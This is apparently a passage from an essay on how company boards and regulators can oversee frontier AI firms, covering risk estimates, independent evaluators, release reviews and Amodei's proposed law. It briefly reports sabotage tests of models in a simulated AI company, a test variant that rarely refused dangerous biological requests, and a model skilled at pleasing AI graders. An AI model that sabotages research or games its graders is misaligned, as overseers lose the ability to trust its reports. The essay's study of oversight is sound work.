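Telling a board that "the risk is low" can mislead it as badly as the chiefs' "fair chance" misled Kennedy. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the danger of losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. A director could ask a more specific question, such as how likely it is that one of the company's agents will break into an outside system in the next six months. The answer should state its assumptions, for instance that monitoring will work as well in use as it did in tests.

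But a numerical estimate can be as poorly founded as a verbal one. METR objected to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Directors can find out who forecasts well by asking many small questions that events will settle within weeks, such as whether outside testers will find a serious flaw. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of 20 predictions should get about 18 right. If only 12 come true, the board should also distrust that person's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which it can't check.

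A company's lawyers may object to putting an estimate of the chance of disaster in writing, since it would look bad in a lawsuit. A regulator that wants honest estimates may have to promise to keep them confidential, which would prevent outsiders from judging them.

### Requiring an option the company does not favor

Managers who want to release a model can offer the board three choices: release it now, release it after a little more testing, or cancel it. The board is very unlikely to cancel a finished model, so these choices have the same fault as McChrystal's. The board would do better to propose an alternative itself, such as selling the model only to vetted customers for six weeks, and have the people who would run that plan work out its cost. A regulator could require each company to keep a plan for what it would do if the government blocked a release.

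Delaying training is a realistic option, because Anthropic has done it. The company postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). It also now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research to make later models more capable.

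Staff who dislike an option, such as a delay, may prepare it badly. They may also be right that customers will go to a rival while the company waits. A single board can't do much to prevent customers from leaving, but a regulator can impose the same delay on every company.

### Keeping an expert staff

OpenAI's safety committee depends on briefings from the managers it oversees. A board could instead hire three or four technical people who answer to the directors and can look at test results before anyone summarizes them. American law has given the audit committees of listed companies a similar power since 2002, letting them hire their own advisers at the company's expense.

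Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the nearest thing a government has to such a staff. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests on three Anthropic models, one of them before its release. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it had chances to sabotage the work. A director would have trouble devising such a test, but could easily ask why the company had not run one itself.

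Regulators in other industries have tried both placing government experts inside companies and borrowing the companies' own experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. They can walk around the plant and read its records without asking first. The commission pays them, limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff, and can order a reactor to shut down.

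Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the hole grew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the owner delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks, and the commission's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to save the owner money.

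The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied for part of its certification of the 737 MAX on Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and a House committee reported in 2020 that key FAA officials had not known about the change. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers doing the FAA's work, in which 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure."

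The FAA had access to plenty of experts, but their careers depended on Boeing. A regulator that lets AI companies' own staff certify their models would repeat this mistake. The METR team at Anthropic is closer to the nuclear inspectors in that Anthropic does not employ it. But Anthropic can require redactions, and no agency with the power to stop anything backs the team.

AI inspectors also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can compare a pressure reading with a known limit. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and by the time inspectors have learned one model well, the company may have replaced it.

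Keeping such people takes money, and METR no longer runs on a small budget. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments, raised over six months. A government institute that pays civil service salaries may struggle to compete for staff with evaluators such as METR, as well as with the AI companies.

### Commissioning a balanced second team

Before a contested release, a board could give two outside teams the same test results. One team should include people who expect the company to have understated the danger, and the other should include people who think such dangers are generally exaggerated. Each team would write a conclusion and then respond to the other's, and the board would read the responses. The 1976 Team B review of CIA estimates of Soviet forces had no outside team of optimists, though later evidence on missile accuracy favored the optimistic view.

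Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names several outside organizations besides METR. The company already works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. Several evaluators are better than one, but if each examines a different danger, no one checks another's reading of the evidence. Anthropic's proposal for American law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, but a board that wants competing assessments needs at least two working on the same question.

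It would also have to look beyond people with close ties to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would probably have to decline the audit. Evaluators with such ties can still criticize a company, as METR did twice with Anthropic in 2026, but a company could always choose an evaluator that wouldn't. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from merely friendly ones.

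### A board's questions before a release

Suppose an AI company wants to release a model next week. To keep the model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the company has trained it to refuse such requests and uses separate filters to check what it is asked and what it answers. In their summary for the board, the managers write that the model has passed its safety tests.

A director could start by asking the engineer who ran the tests whether they covered the version the company is about to sell, because versions of a model can behave differently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of OpenAI's model, tested with the filters off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Every variant with full production safeguards had refused them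 throughout.

The director should next ask how many requests the testers tried. If they tried 300 and the model refused them all, its failure rate could still be nearly 1 in 100, because a model that fails once in every 100 requests on average would get through 300 without a failure about 5 percent of the time. The director should also ask whether the requests resemble what a determined person would try.

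Overseers can also check the assumptions behind a risk estimate. If the filters miss one dangerous request in 100 and the model wrongly answers one in 100, the managers may multiply the two rates and report that only one in 10,000 will get past both. That is right only if the two failures are unrelated. If the requests that get past the filters also tend to get past the model, the true figure could be close to one in 100. It would also be about one in 100 if the model hardly ever refused and the system relied on the filters alone, which is why SecureBio's finding mattered even though the complete system had refused every request.

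The board can now ask for its alternative, such as a release to vetted laboratories followed by general access a month later. It should hear from the person who would run that release, and from the sales staff about what it would cost. If the safety team puts the chance of serious misuse at 2 percent and the product team puts it at 0.1 percent, the disagreement is worth giving to two outside teams. Before voting, the directors should write down the estimates and what would prove them wrong, then review both after three months.

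There may not be time for all this before a release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and to updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. A director who waited for the final report would have had a weekend and one working day to act on it. Preliminary findings had been ready since 30 October, so directors should ask for those.

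Part-time directors will also get a long release document called a system card. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), skipping whatever looks exactly as expected. Directors can sensibly do the same, provided someone on the board's staff knows what to expect.

### Are Amodei's proposals regulatory capture?

In September 2026, Amodei first proposed putting evaluators inside every frontier AI company. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

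On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would go much further. As Stanton describes it, the law would require companies to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and the law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

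Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures, such as the 14-day wait, as first steps toward following these principles. He says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, since one defector could put the public at risk.

The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most. The suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules or regulators that serve its own interests. Critics had already accused Anthropic and OpenAI in September of using safety fears to promote rules that would shield them from competition and liability, according to a CNBC report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

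One thing critics can mean by this is that the rules would burden small rivals more than Anthropic. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, made this point about banks in the same report. Constant supervision is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily. The law could reduce this problem by covering only companies that train the most capable models, as Amodei intends. A limit on the industry's pace is harder to defend against this criticism, because it might help whichever company is ahead stay there. Requiring companies to wait before using a new model for research could have the opposite effect, by giving rivals time to catch up.

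The other worry is that the companies would control their overseers. Hill pointed out that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. She thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, decides what they see and can ignore them. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto, though he said they can force a company to make an informed decision.

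The November plan partly answers Hill because it lets the government block a model, but how far it does so depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. Letting the companies choose them would risk repeating Boeing's problem. If an agency assigned the evaluators and collected the fees, they would be more like nuclear inspectors. Hill also concedes that bank supervisors, despite their powers, have failed to prevent major collapses and have often been accused of being too close to the banks.

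If Anthropic might gain from a rule, that is a good reason to have somebody else write it, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there needs to be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies." Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Cohen expects Trump to veto what they pass.

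### Can AI help overseers judge research?

If regulators can't hire enough researchers, they might use AI to read the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do one part of this job, judging research proposals. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and counted how often each model preferred the one that experienced researchers had preferred. The researchers had first talked through their disagreements, and the test uses only judgments they felt strongly about. Even so, human agreement was an estimated 77 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time.

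The model's score was about 55 pairs out of 92. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the model had any judgment of this kind. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so both might do better with more.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on a different skill, taste in experimental research, where running an experiment can show whether it was a good choice. Overseers often face questions that no experiment can settle in time, such as whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on much stronger ones. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for reasoning about questions of this kind because so little practical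 feedback is available on it.

A board should also be wary of judging AI-written plans by how well they are written. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers that people published that year, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success. Directors without technical training can judge presentation fairly well but can hardly judge a plan's chance of success, so AI-written plans may seem better to them than they are.

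An overseer also cannot yet treat a model as another member of staff. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Models could still help with narrower jobs that a person can check, such as finding where a new risk report contradicts the last one or redoing the arithmetic in a summary. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. So if a company's model wrote the safety report, a regulator should not rely on another model alone to grade it.
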